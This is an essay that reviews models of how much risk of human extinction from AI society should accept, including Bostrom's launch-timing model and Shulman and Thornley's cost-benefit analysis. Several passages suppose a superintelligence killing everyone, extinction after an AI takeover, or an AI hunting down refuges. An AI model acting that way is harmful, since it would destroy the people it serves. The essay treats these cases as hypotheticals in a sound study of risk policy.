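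The gap arises because later people have less to gain from AI. Without it, consumption still grows by 2% a year, so a year's welfare rises from 6 now to 6.5 in 35 years and about 6.87 in a century. A singularity would lift it to 7 in every year. A planner who cared only about welfare this year would accept a 14% risk of extinction for that. The acceptable risk falls to 1.9% for a planner who cared only about welfare a century from now, and to 0.3% for one who cared only about welfare two centuries from now. The 7.1% is a weighted average of all such figures, and lower discounting gives more weight to the later, lower ones.

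Jones notes that poorer people alive today, by contrast, would be more willing than average to gamble for higher living standards. Someone with half the average American consumption has a yearly welfare of 5 on the same scale, so counting only this year's welfare, they would accept a risk of 29%.

In Growiec and Prettner's model, people also accept more risk from AI when they face a danger from some other source. If *M* is 1% a year instead of 0.1%, the acceptable risk for everyone rises from 0.7% to 4.8%. Growiec and Prettner call it a paradox that, in a related result, people who think extinction is more likely care less about the future and want to invest less in preventing extinction. They allow an exception when people believe a particular measure would work, since that belief would also lower the risk they expect. With the 20% extinction risk per century in Thorstad's examples, *M*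 is about 0.22%, and the acceptable risks are 1.4% for everyone and 5.4% for the living. So even a planner whose only reason to discount is a fairly high risk of extinction should be much more cautious than the living.

They also calculate the discount rate for a "selfish gene", since a child carries on only about half of a parent's genome. If each birth offsets half a death, the effective rate at *M* = 0.1% is 0.6%, and the acceptable risk is 3.3%. This is one way to model people who care about their descendants, but less than about themselves, and the results fall between the two columns.

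### When later people have more to gain

With logarithmic utility, leaving out future people lowers the acceptable risk instead of raising it. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, so the welfare gap between an economy growing at 10% a year and one growing at 2% keeps widening, and later people would gain the most from AI. Counting everyone, the acceptable risk for 10% growth is 36%, and removing births lowers it to 29%. As the effective discount rate approaches zero, the acceptable risk rises towards 80%.

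Something similar can happen at a risk aversion of 2. Houlden relays a point from the economist Philip Trammell that someone with infinite wealth now can probably live better than someone with infinite wealth could a thousand years ago, because new products exist. So the highest possible welfare may rise over time. Suppose AI would raise it from 7 to 10 and nothing else could. At an effective rate of 2%, the acceptable risk for a singularity would be 35%, and it would fall only to 30% as the rate approached zero. In Jones's version, the acceptable risk falls to zero because ordinary growth eventually brings people almost everything that AI could.

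Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which they revised in April 2026, calibrate a similar model with 1.75% growth without AI and 5% to 40% with it. Their planner adds up average welfare in each period, so the number of people alive at a given date makes no difference. They note that the same figures also apply to total welfare if the discount rate already has population growth subtracted from it. Either way, later generations are in the sum. At a discount rate of 3% and 30% growth with AI, the acceptable risks of immediate extinction are:

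| Risk aversion | Acceptable risk |
| --- | --- |
| 0.7 | any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

(Their text gives 0.0028% for a risk aversion of 1.5, but this is a slip, since their results table has the fraction 0.0028.)

The lower two figures are much smaller than Jones's because Growiec and Prettner's model places a much higher value on life. It sets welfare to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. At a risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. Using Jones's value and keeping everything else the same raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 16%. Changing how much living people value their own lives therefore affects the acceptable risk far more than leaving out births does at ordinary discount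 rates.

Growiec and Prettner say that a more patient planner accepts a higher risk of immediate extinction. In their figures for 30% growth, this is true at a risk aversion of 1, where the acceptable risk rises from 34% to 88% as the discount rate falls from 5% to 0.2%. At a risk aversion of 1.5, the same change in the discount rate lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%. They prefer risk aversion values above 1, which most estimates for individuals support, but warn that how a person spreads consumption over a lifetime may be a poor guide to how humanity should treat the risk of extinction. They add that the few political leaders or company heads who make the decision may be much less risk-averse than most people.

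They also ask how soon extinction could come if it were certain to follow an AI takeover. With a 3% discount rate, 30% growth and a risk aversion of 1, the planner would accept extinction as soon as 42 years after the takeover. With a risk aversion of 1.5, extinction would have to be at least 196 years away. The planner counts people who would be born after those dates, but discounting at 3% a year gives welfare 42 years away about 28% of the weight of welfare today, and welfare 196 years away only 0.3%.

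### Longer lives and the 90% cutoff

Jones then supposes that AI also halves mortality, from 1% a year to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The acceptable risk for 10% growth rises from 4.9% to 29% at a risk aversion of 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% at a risk aversion of 3. Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as extinction risk. Extra consumption soon adds little to welfare, but an extra year of life is worth as much as a year lost to extinction.

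In Jones's calculations, whether a lower discount rate reduces or raises the acceptable risk depends on whether AI reduces mortality. Jones lowers *ρ* − *b* from 1% to −0.45%, assuming infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2. If mortality stays the same, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the lower rate gives more weight to a future that extinction would destroy. If AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%.

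His explanation is that the planner now values many future generations, all of whom benefit from living longer. But the calculation depends on how many people there are. Without AI, the effective rate is 0.55%, so the future is worth about 180 years of today's population at the highest possible welfare, or slightly less because people take time to get rich. With AI, the rate is 0.05% and the future is worth 2,000 years, because mortality falls but the birth rate doesn't, so the population grows by an extra 0.5% a year forever. A population that would otherwise have stayed constant would be about 150 times larger after a thousand years.

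Keeping the birth rate the same is a strong assumption, because it means that families double in size when lifespans double. With births at 1% of the population a year, a person who lives for 100 years has one child on average (two per woman), and a person who lives for 200 years has two (four per woman). Most of the 91% therefore comes from AI doubling the size of families.

Jones anticipates part of this objection with another example, in which the number of births each year is fixed. Suppose 80 million people are born every year and live for 100 years, so 8 billion are alive at any time. If they live for 200 years instead, 16 billion are alive. Without discounting, total welfare doubles, and a utilitarian would accept an extinction risk of up to 50%. Jones concludes that the constant birth rate is not important to his result.

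This removes the endless growth, but longer lives still enlarge the population. Suppose instead that the Earth's limits or a society's rules keep the number of people alive at 8 billion. (The population would also stay the same size if people who lived twice as long had their children at twice the age.) If everyone lives for 200 years, only 40 million people can be born each year. The total number of years lived is the same as before, so total welfare doesn't change. The acceptable risk for doubling everyone's lifespan falls from 50% to zero.

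We can make the same change in Jones's richer model by letting births fall as much as deaths do. Assuming again that births are 1% a year without AI, the acceptable risks for infinite consumption at a risk aversion of 2 are:

| Who counts | Mortality unchanged | Mortality halved, birth rate unchanged | Mortality halved, population size unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone, *ρ* = 2% | 7.1% | 30% | 7.1% |
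| Only the living, *ρ* = 2% | 8.6% | 24% | 24% |
| Everyone, *ρ* = 0.55% | 3.1% | 91% | 3.1% |
| Only the living, *ρ* = 0.55% | 6.2% | 36% | 36% |

If the birth rate is unchanged, leaving out people not yet born makes society more cautious, because most of the benefit would go to extra people. If the population can't grow, leaving them out makes society much less cautious. Living people still gain a century of life each, but for a planner who counts everyone, those years only replace years that other people would have lived. At *ρ* = 0, living people would accept a 52% risk, while the risk that planner would accept approaches zero.

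The sum in the last column treats two 100-year lives as equal in value to one 200-year life. With a positive critical level, the one long life is better. If each year of life is worth 1 and a critical level of 20 is subtracted from each life, the two shorter lives count for 160 and the long life for 180, so doubling lifespans in a population of fixed size would justify a risk of up to 11%. On a person-affecting view, people who are never born because others live longer lose nothing, and the figures for the living are the right ones.

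The 91% figure seems to appear only in the working paper. In August 2025 slides summarizing the published article, Jones gives an acceptable extinction risk of about 25% for halving mortality at a risk aversion of 3, even if the social discount rate falls to zero. Houlden describes a version of the model with one discount rate for a person's own future and another for later generations. Someone who discounts their own future by 1% a year and faces 1% mortality values their life at 1/0.02 = 50 years of welfare. Halving mortality raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. Every life is then worth a third more, so the planner accepts a risk of up to 25%, however many generations follow.

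In this version the population no longer grows faster forever, but the 25% figure still depends on as many people being born each year as before. If the number of people alive at once is fixed, only half as many are born. Each life is worth a third more, so the total value is two-thirds of the original. A planner who gave every generation equal weight would then reject the longer lives even at no risk, but someone alive today who cared only about their own life would still accept a 25% risk to get a longer one.

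## Life-expectancy models for people alive today

In most of Jones's calculations, the planner counts people born after the decision about AI. Bostrom deliberately leaves them out in his 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He asks which launch date would give people alive now the longest and best lives, and defers to future work the question of which date is best from an impersonal view. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as digital minds with moral status.

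Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a bypass operation for severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as some writers have. The patient may die on the operating table, but without surgery will die soon anyway. About 170,000 people die every day, so living people are also in danger if nobody builds superintelligence. The comparison fits each living person fairly well but fits humanity less well. Without superintelligence, everyone alive now would die but other people would be born, whereas a superintelligence that killed everyone would also prevent those births.

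### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. He supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years (1/0.0007).

If launching now carries a risk *δ* of killing everyone immediately, a living person can expect (1 − *δ*) × 1,400 more years. This is more than 40 as long as

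*δ* < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97%.

At a risk of exactly 97%, people would still have 42 expected years, two more than without superintelligence.

The cutoff is lower if AI does less for health. If AI adds 20 years of life instead of 1,360, the cutoff is 33%, or 67% if those lives are also twice as good. But living people can be very doubtful about the benefits and still accept a large risk. If a successful launch had only a one-in-ten chance of bringing 1,400-year lives and otherwise changed nothing, their remaining life expectancy after it would be 176 years, and the cutoff would be 77%.

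### How long to wait

A society can also launch later, after more safety research. The risk of catastrophe is then lower, but some people die during the wait. In Bostrom's basic timing model, everyone has the same constant risk of dying, *m*₀ = 1/40 a year before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. Write *S* for the chance that someone alive now lives to see the launch, and *p* for the risk of extinction at that moment. Expected remaining life is then

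40 × (1 − *S*) + 1,400 × *S* × (1 − *p*).

The first part is the time people live before the launch, and the second is the time they can expect to live after it. Waiting lowers both *S* and *p*.

Suppose *p* falls at a continuous rate *r*. For someone still alive, waiting one more year adds that year of life and about *r* × *p* × 1,400 years through the lower risk. It costs *m*₀ × (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years, because the person may die before the launch. The gain and the cost are equal when

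*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

and society should launch once the risk has fallen to this level. From a starting risk of *p*₀, that takes

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln(*p*₀/*p*\*) years.

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105. At first, waiting another year gains about 75 years of expected life and loses 17.5, so society should wait. The gain and loss become equal after 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to 19% and 21% of the people alive at the start have died. Launching then gives a life expectancy, measured from the start and counting those who die while waiting, of 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

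Slower safety research doesn't always justify a longer wait. If the risk fell by only 1% a year, society should launch immediately at a 50% risk, because too many people would die while it waited for a small improvement. If the risk halved every year, the best wait would be 3.9 years.

In this model, a planner who counts only the living does eventually launch. The rule is to launch at a risk of 19%, whoever is alive at the time, so people born during the wait would choose the same date. One reader of the paper had worried that the planner would never launch, because each year's new set of living people would bring a new reason to wait. That could still happen in practice, since Bostrom notes that if the people in charge are always healthy and fairly young, each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades.

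### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Bostrom also tries the model with a discount rate on later years, a better quality of life after the launch, and extra years that become less valuable as a life gets longer. The table adds these changes one at a time to the case above. The waits are his figures, and the other two columns follow from his formulas.

| Assumptions | Wait | Risk at launch | Cutoff if safety never improves |
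| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic model | 9.4 years | 19% | 97% |
| Discount rate of 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% | 44% |
| Life after the launch also twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% | 72% |
| Extra years also worth less and less | 8.4 years | 21% | 61% |

Discounting makes living people more cautious because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. It greatly lowers the highest risk they would accept but hardly changes how long they would wait to launch. If life after the launch would be better as well as longer, living people have a reason to hurry, and a high discount rate can then shorten the wait.

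The last row uses estimates from health economics of how the value of a lifespan rises with its length. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. People with the preferences in the last row would refuse it too, but they would accept a 40% chance of immediate death in return for doubling the value of their remaining discounted years. They still seem very willing to gamble. Nobody has had to choose between lives of 40 and 1,400 years, so the estimates may not apply to such long lives.

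In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety research speeds up once a system is ready to deploy, because researchers can then study the system itself. The best plan in these models is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years. A medical breakthrough that didn't need superintelligence would justify a longer wait, since fewer people would die in the meantime. Bostrom models this possibility but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

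### The old and the worse off

The best launch date also differs from person to person. If the starting risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the formula has someone who expects to live another 10 years wait about four months and launch at a risk of 48%, while someone who expects another 70 years would wait 14 years and launch at 11%. Bostrom adds that poor and unhappy people have less to lose, so they should generally prefer earlier dates than comfortable people.

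A policy that gives extra weight to the worse off would therefore usually launch sooner. How much sooner depends partly on who counts as worse off. Old people get extra weight if the worse off are those with the fewest years left. If the worse off are instead those whose whole lives will be shortest, young people in rich countries lose some weight, because Bostrom expects medical progress to let them live longer than most of today's older people. The effect in poor countries is harder to judge because more children die there.

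The extra weight can also go to the young. Some people think that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but that living much longer adds little. On this view, young people have the most to lose from an early AI launch and old people have little to gain, so the best launch date is much later. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

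This comparison excludes people not yet born. Unlike a 90-year-old, they cannot die while society waits, and a safer launch makes it more likely that they will be born.

### Adding later generations

The life-expectancy formula can include them with one more number. Let *F* be the years that people not yet born will live if humanity survives, divided by the number of people alive now. If the population stays at its present size, an *F* of 1,400 means that humanity lasts for roughly another 1,400 years. Assume for now that *F* is the same with or without AI and that extinction reduces it to zero. Total life-years per living person are then 40 + *F* without AI and 1,400 + *F* after a successful launch, so the acceptable risk is

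*δ*\* = 1 − (40 + *F*)/(1,400 + *F*) = 1,360/(1,400 + *F*).

Adding (1 − *p*) × *F* to the timing formula gives a new launch date for the earlier case:

| *F* | Acceptable risk of launching now | Best wait | Risk at launch | Living people who die while waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% | 21% |
| 1,400 | 49% | 17 years | 8% | 35% |
| 12,200 | 10% | 37 years | 1% | 61% |
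| 100,000 | 1.3% | 63 years | 0.07% | 79% |

The last column shows what living people give up for the extra safety. At *F* = 12,200, most of them die before the launch, and their life expectancy at the start is about 570 years instead of 910.

The acceptable risk falls to a few percent only if the future is long, because the living could gain so much. With 100 billion later people living 80 years each, as in earlier examples, *F* is only 1,000 and the acceptable risk is 57%. In one of those examples, the same number of people lowered the acceptable risk to 1.3%, but there AI raised the welfare of the living by only a sixth. With the 20% extinction risk per century that Thorstad uses, the expected number of later people is 40 billion, as before, so *F* is 400 and the acceptable risk is 76%. With 10¹⁴ later lives, the lowest population estimate that Greaves and MacAskill use, *F* is a million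 and the acceptable risk is 0.14%.

The launch date is more sensitive to a little concern for later people. One reader rebuilt the model and assumed that the living would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. In the case above, this extends the wait from 9.4 years to about 20 and cuts the risk at launch from 19% to 6%. Giving up 1%, or about nine years out of 910, extends the wait to 12 years and cuts the risk to 14%. Near the date that is best for the living, a slight delay barely reduces their life expectancy, while the risk keeps falling by 10% a year.

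### What could change these figures

These figures assume that later people gain nothing from AI. If they also lived for 1,400 years instead of 40, and just as many were born, total future life-years would increase 35-fold and the acceptable risk would be 97% again, however long humanity lasted. But if the Earth could support only a fixed number of people at a time, the acceptable risk would be zero, as with the longer lives in Jones's model.

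AI might also help humanity last longer. Bostrom suggests it could help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. If AI doubled *F* from 12,200 to 24,400, the acceptable risk would rise from 10% to 53%.

Other dangers also limit how long it makes sense to wait. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the one-off risk of launching AI against the continuing risk that something else destroys humanity first. He was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. A planner who cares only about humanity's survival should launch when another year of safety research would raise the chance of a successful launch by the same percentage as other dangers would lower humanity's chance of surviving until the launch. If those dangers amount to 20%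 per century, AI would end them, and AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the planner should launch after 30 years, when AI risk is 2%. A larger future population would not make this planner wait longer.

If AIs took humanity's place, which the essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* calls a "catastrophe of replacement", extinction might not reduce *F* to zero. If the AI lives were worth half as much in total as the human lives they replaced, the acceptable risk at *F* = 12,200 would be 18% instead of 10%. The value of the AI lives depends on whether the AIs would be conscious and live well.

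As in Jones's model, discounting reduces the difference that later people make. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the acceptable risk for launching now is 44% if only living people count. Counting later generations as well lowers it only to 30% if the population stays constant, even if humanity lasts forever.

A planner who counts later people also has to be much surer of AI's benefits. If a successful launch has only a one-in-ten chance of bringing 1,400-year lives, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 77% when only living people count. When the planner also counts 12,200 later life-years per living person (*F* = 12,200), the same doubt lowers it from 10% to 1.1%. Living people have only 40 years each to lose, so even a small chance of a thousand more can justify a large risk, but not when the later life-years would be lost too.

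### Grandchildren and grandparents

A model that counts only living people could still include their concern for others. An old woman might prefer a later launch than would be best for her, because her grandson has decades ahead of him. Bostrom replies that the grandson may want an earlier launch for her sake. People love their parents and grandparents as well as their children, so he expects these preferences to roughly cancel out. If policy gives extra weight to the old because they are worse off, he thinks their concern for younger people might make the best date slightly later.

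This seems reasonable for a grandmother and grandson who are both alive. In the earlier case, she might prefer to wait four months and he might prefer 14 years, and their concern for each other would bring their preferred dates closer together. But it can't offset her concern for grandchildren who haven't been born, since they can't ask for an earlier launch for her sake.

Bostrom acknowledges in a note that people may have preferences about possible future generations, but his models don't include them. Under the earlier altruism model with *β* = 0.8, all later generations together count four times as much as the living. If each generation's lives are worth the same 40 years, *F* is 160. The acceptable risk then falls only from 97% to 87%, and the wait increases by about a year. The same altruism cut the acceptable risk by three-quarters when AI offered the living a gain of 25%. Here the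 possible gain is 1,360 years each, so the living would need to care far more about later generations to change the results much.

### A certain massacre passes the same test

Bostrom writes in another note that the risk in his model can represent the expected share of humanity that dies at the launch. A reader applied this to a case in which launching superintelligence would certainly kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be 42 years, so the launch would pass the simple test, though hardly anyone would accept it.

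The reader then argued that the gamble is worse than this massacre for anyone who cares about future generations, because the massacre would leave 240 million survivors who could have children. Jones made the same comparison with a much smaller number, 10%. The argument also applies to later launch dates, because launching at a risk of 19% gives the living the same life expectancy as killing 19% of them for certain.

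Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable, and that his later models include some of what it leaves out. He also said that killing a random group of people may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the results look equally good. And a lottery that kills most people gives everyone the same chance but leaves the survivors far better off than the dead.

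These are good reasons to think the massacre is worse than its average suggests, but they don't show that the gamble is acceptable or answer the point about later generations. Someone could object to the massacre because it means deliberate killing, and to the gamble because it might end humanity.

### Whose wishes the model leaves out

Another reader of Bostrom's paper objected that ordinary people want things the model doesn't measure, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, and a world they can understand. A critic in the same discussion was confident that any elected politician, if asked, would call it catastrophic for everyone to become infertile but live happily until they died. That scenario is almost exactly the Last Generation policy, which has no downside in a model that counts only life expectancy.

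Others doubted that this concern is strong. One pointed to falling birth rates and to how readily people put cheap fuel ahead of the future climate. Bostrom similarly noted that governments spend far more on people alive now than on preventing climate change, and often leave large debts to later generations. He thinks they come closer to serving current citizens than to counting all possible people equally.

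The critic agreed that governments don't value future people as much as current ones, but said that indifference to extinction is a very different position. Living people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations are far from valuing them as much as themselves, but they would still wait twice as long to launch as the model recommends.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom makes the related objection that the analysis leaves out concern for future generations, which he himself has. He also expects that most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, and would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. A defender of the model could reply that people are confused about what is good for them. Haggstrom considers that a form of paternalism and won't accept it when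 it means taking a large chance that everyone dies.

He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises the paper for not discussing consent. Asking everyone alive would take into account their wishes for humanity's future as well as their hopes for a longer life. It would protect people not yet born only to the extent that those wishes for the future were strong.

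### One part of a wider view

Bostrom told his critics that he would not endorse a person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a better view, like a party in a "moral parliament" where different theories have seats. Working out what each part implies is normal in philosophy, and his earlier papers had mostly taken an impersonal perspective. He also says in the paper that its results don't support any particular policy without further argument.

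Critics replied that the paper doesn't always read that way. Its conclusion presents the comparison with surgery as generally true, without adding that it holds only if we leave out later generations. Bostrom answered that the title already limits the analysis to existing people. The critic who had raised the politician example objected that existing people care about the future too, so "considerations for existing people" covers more than their own life expectancy. Haggstrom suspects that the stated limits will let Bostrom disown policies that readers take from the paper. He would also have preferred the impersonal analysis to be published first, since a catastrophe might happen before it appears.

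The moral parliament affects the acceptable risk only if someone specifies how to combine its parts. Suppose a society gives each later life-year 1% of the weight of a life-year for someone alive now. With 10¹⁴ later people, *F* falls from a million to an effective 10,000, and the acceptable risk is 12%. That is far closer to the 0.14% from counting later people equally than to the 97% from leaving them out. A parliament could instead let the parties bargain, so that the size of the future population alone didn't determine the result. The parties might agree to launch fairly soon for the sake of people who are old or ill, but only after waiting long enough to remove most of the risk.

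## Cost-benefit analysis that counts only the living

If living people's own interests already justify nearly every worthwhile safety measure, a government can set its policy without deciding how much later people count. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that this is roughly the situation today. They see two problems with basing policy on the longtermist argument. Many people reject its premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed, and anyone who accepts the premise can use it to justify extreme sacrifices by living people for tiny reductions in risk. They propose ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, which American agencies already use for road safety and pollution rules.

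They ask how much to spend on making the world safer. The acceptable risk concerns whether to go ahead with AI at all, and an answer to the first question doesn't necessarily apply to the second.

### What a small cut in risk is worth

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these give about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. The average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

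Their package of safety measures would cost about $320 billion over a decade, which they round up to $400 billion. Most of it pays for protection against pandemics, such as prototype vaccines, safer laboratories and a network that looks for new pathogens in wastewater. Research on AI safety and governance accounts for at most $10 billion. They assume that the whole package would lower the risk of catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points, and value this in three steps:

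- A global catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- Agencies value such reductions by what people will pay for slightly lower risks of death. The lowest figure that the Department of Transportation uses is $7 million for each life saved in expectation, which makes the total $1.27 trillion.
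- If all the benefit comes at the end of the decade, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

The benefit is more than one and a half times the cost. About 80% of the American life-years saved, worth $517 billion, belong to people alive today, so the package would still be worth more than it costs if nobody else counted. The rest belong mainly to children born before the catastrophe would have struck. The calculation excludes people whose births the catastrophe would have prevented.

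The least certain number is the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which is a judgement, not a measurement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. If only the living count, the package needs to lower the risk by about 0.08 points to pay for itself, which leaves little margin. The $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it prevented a catastrophe in only about one world in 50,000.

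They deliberately chose other assumptions that make the package look worse than they think it is. They believe 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the risk reduction. With that figure, a discount rate of 3% and the department's main value of $11.8 million per life, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. The pandemic measures can also be justified from the record of a past pandemic, whereas AI has no comparable record. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures would cost.

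Jones comes to a similar conclusion for AI alone. He notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. How much to spend also depends on how far spending reduces the risk. Jones's main case assumes that spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. This gives the 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years mentioned earlier, without placing any value on future generations.

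He then repeats the calculation with 10 million random combinations of assumptions. Selfish people should spend 8.1% of GDP on average, and at least 1% in about two-thirds of the cases. In the other third they should spend nothing, because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. Shulman and Thornley estimated that the world was spending under $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic AI risk when they wrote.

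### What counting later people would add

Shulman and Thornley compare their approach with a "strong longtermist policy", based on the premise that the loss of future generations would be overwhelming. They expect that policy to reduce existential risk only slightly more than theirs would, because the best measures for protecting humanity's future also save living people cheaply. A government that counts only the living would fund those measures anyway, and the remaining ones are less effective.

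Safety measures also overlap, so each removes less risk once another is in place. In their example, there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, which makes the total risk 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance and a detection network would halve the second, so either one alone would remove 0.5 percentage points. Once the network exists, safer research would remove only another 0.25.

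They don't estimate the gap between the two policies, but Jones's model allows a rough check. The risk starts at 1% and spending can't push it below 0.5%. The first two rows below are his results, and the third comes from putting the 100 billion later people of the earlier examples into his equation:

| Later people counted | Share of GDP spent each year | Extinction risk left |
| --- | --- | --- |
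| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| As many as are alive today | 29.5% | 0.56% |
| 100 billion | 51% | 0.51% |

In Jones's model, selfish people already spend enough to remove two-thirds of the risk that money can remove. Counting 100 billion more people triples the spending and removes most of the rest. This fits Shulman and Thornley's claim fairly well, although Jones assumed diminishing returns rather than finding them. Their claim is weaker where selfish people would spend nothing. When Jones counts as many later people as are alive today, the share of cases in which spending should be zero falls from 33% to 15%. So in nearly a fifth of his cases, spending nothing is right only if later people are left out.

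Shulman and Thornley call a budget like the one in the last row democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it. They mention cuts to Social Security and medical care, large salaries for researchers who agree to stay away from risky technologies, and underground colonies whose residents never rejoin the rest of the world.

Someone who counts later people equally would not consider the extra reduction small, even if it is a small share of the risk. The risk falls by about 0.15 percentage points between the first and last rows, which is 150 million expected lives if 100 billion people are at stake. Shulman and Thornley still think longtermists should commit themselves, in private as well as in public, to policies that pass a cost-benefit test based on citizens' preferences. They think longtermists owe their fellow citizens that respect. They also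 worry that people who expect longtermists to impose heavy burdens once in power will shut them out of politics, which would hurt both living and future people.

### Refuges and moral commitments

Self-interest justifies very little spending on what Shulman and Thornley call "pure longtermist goods", which improve humanity's prospects without doing much for people alive now. Their main example is a large, well-stocked refuge from which survivors could rebuild civilisation.

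Suppose that refuges would hold 10,000 Americans, and that there is a 1% chance this decade of a disaster that kills everyone outside them. They save 100 living people in expectation, worth $700 million at $7 million each. If the survivors had a one-in-ten chance of rebuilding, and 100 billion people would then be born, the refuges would also add 100 million expected births. A sum of self-regarding preferences includes the 100 people and leaves out the 100 million. (Refuges seem better suited to pandemics and nuclear winters than to an AI system that is trying to kill everyone, since it might be able to find them.)

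To fill this gap, Shulman and Thornley would count altruistic willingness to pay, meaning what living people would pay to uphold a moral commitment, such as one to future generations. The legal scholars Posner and Sunstein argue for counting it in *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2017). In their example, Sam gives $1,000 a year to a charity that protects dolphins, and he is unhappy when he hears that fishing nets have killed some. A law that protects dolphins therefore makes him better off, and his willingness to pay is the best measure of how much.

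American regulators have occasionally reasoned this way. For a rule against rape in prisons, the Department of Justice used a survey in which people were willing to pay about $310,000 to prevent one rape. For rules on wheelchair access, it calculated that each requirement would break even if the average American valued it at 2 to 7 cents a year. Posner and Sunstein want agencies to treat future generations similarly, whether or not they also count those generations' welfare directly.

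If people like Sam, who care about the dolphins, disappeared, the dolphins would be worth nothing in this part of the calculation, though killing them needlessly would be just as wrong. Posner and Sunstein accept this because willingness to pay measures the loss to people who care about something, not its moral importance. Likewise, people not yet born count in this part of the calculation only as much as living people would pay to protect them, whatever their moral importance.

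Extinction raises a further difficulty for Shulman and Thornley's argument. They would not count what a person would pay on principle to save dolphins if that person would feel no worse after the dolphins died. After a sudden extinction, nobody is left to feel worse. People may worry beforehand, and a refuge might ease that worry, but that relief is probably worth much less to them than humanity's survival. Shulman and Thornley note that extinction harms people most directly if welfare consists in getting what they want, since an unfulfilled wish then counts as a loss even if nobody feels it. Counting the full amount that people would pay for humanity to survive seems to need that theory of welfare.

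If Americans would pay an average of $5 each a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley say is enough to build extensive refuges. In the example above, that is $16.5 billion over a decade, compared with $700 million from self-interest. The $5 is an illustration, not a finding about what people would pay. Shulman and Thornley hope advocacy could raise the real amount, and they point to the growth of environmentalism and to surveys on how people judge extinction.

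One objection to counting altruism is that people care about one another's costs as well as one another's benefits. Suppose Ann and Ben each value the protection they get from a safety rule at $100, but each must pay $120 for it, so the rule isn't worth having. If each cares half as much about the other as about themselves, Ben's protection is worth another $50 to Ann. That brings her benefit to $150, which is more than the $120 she pays. But she also minds that Ben has to pay $120, which adds $60 to her cost and brings it to $180, so the rule still isn't worth having.

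Shulman and Thornley agree with this reasoning but think it doesn't apply here, because later people will not pay for refuges built today. Ann's concern for them therefore adds a benefit without adding a cost. This holds as long as the living pay, but if the government borrows the money, later taxpayers will cover part of it.

### Ord's objections

In reply to a version of the chapter that Shulman and Thornley (2023) posted online, Ord agreed that concern for living people justifies substantial spending on existential risk, but doubted that it justifies enough.

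Ord's first worry was that the calculation depends on the United States being large and rich. Britain has about a fifth as many people and, by his estimate, values a life at about a fifth of the American figure, so the benefits to Britain would be about one twenty-fifth as large. Even on Shulman and Thornley's most favourable assumptions, those benefits are roughly $320 billion, which would barely match the estimated cost of the package and fall short of the rounded-up $400 billion. They replied that countries could share the cost. Ord pointed out that international agreements are hard to reach, and that relying on them weakens the claim that governments needn't look beyond cost-benefit analysis. Thornley gave the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as a counterexample, since analysis suggested that the United States would gain by acting alone and gain more if others joined.

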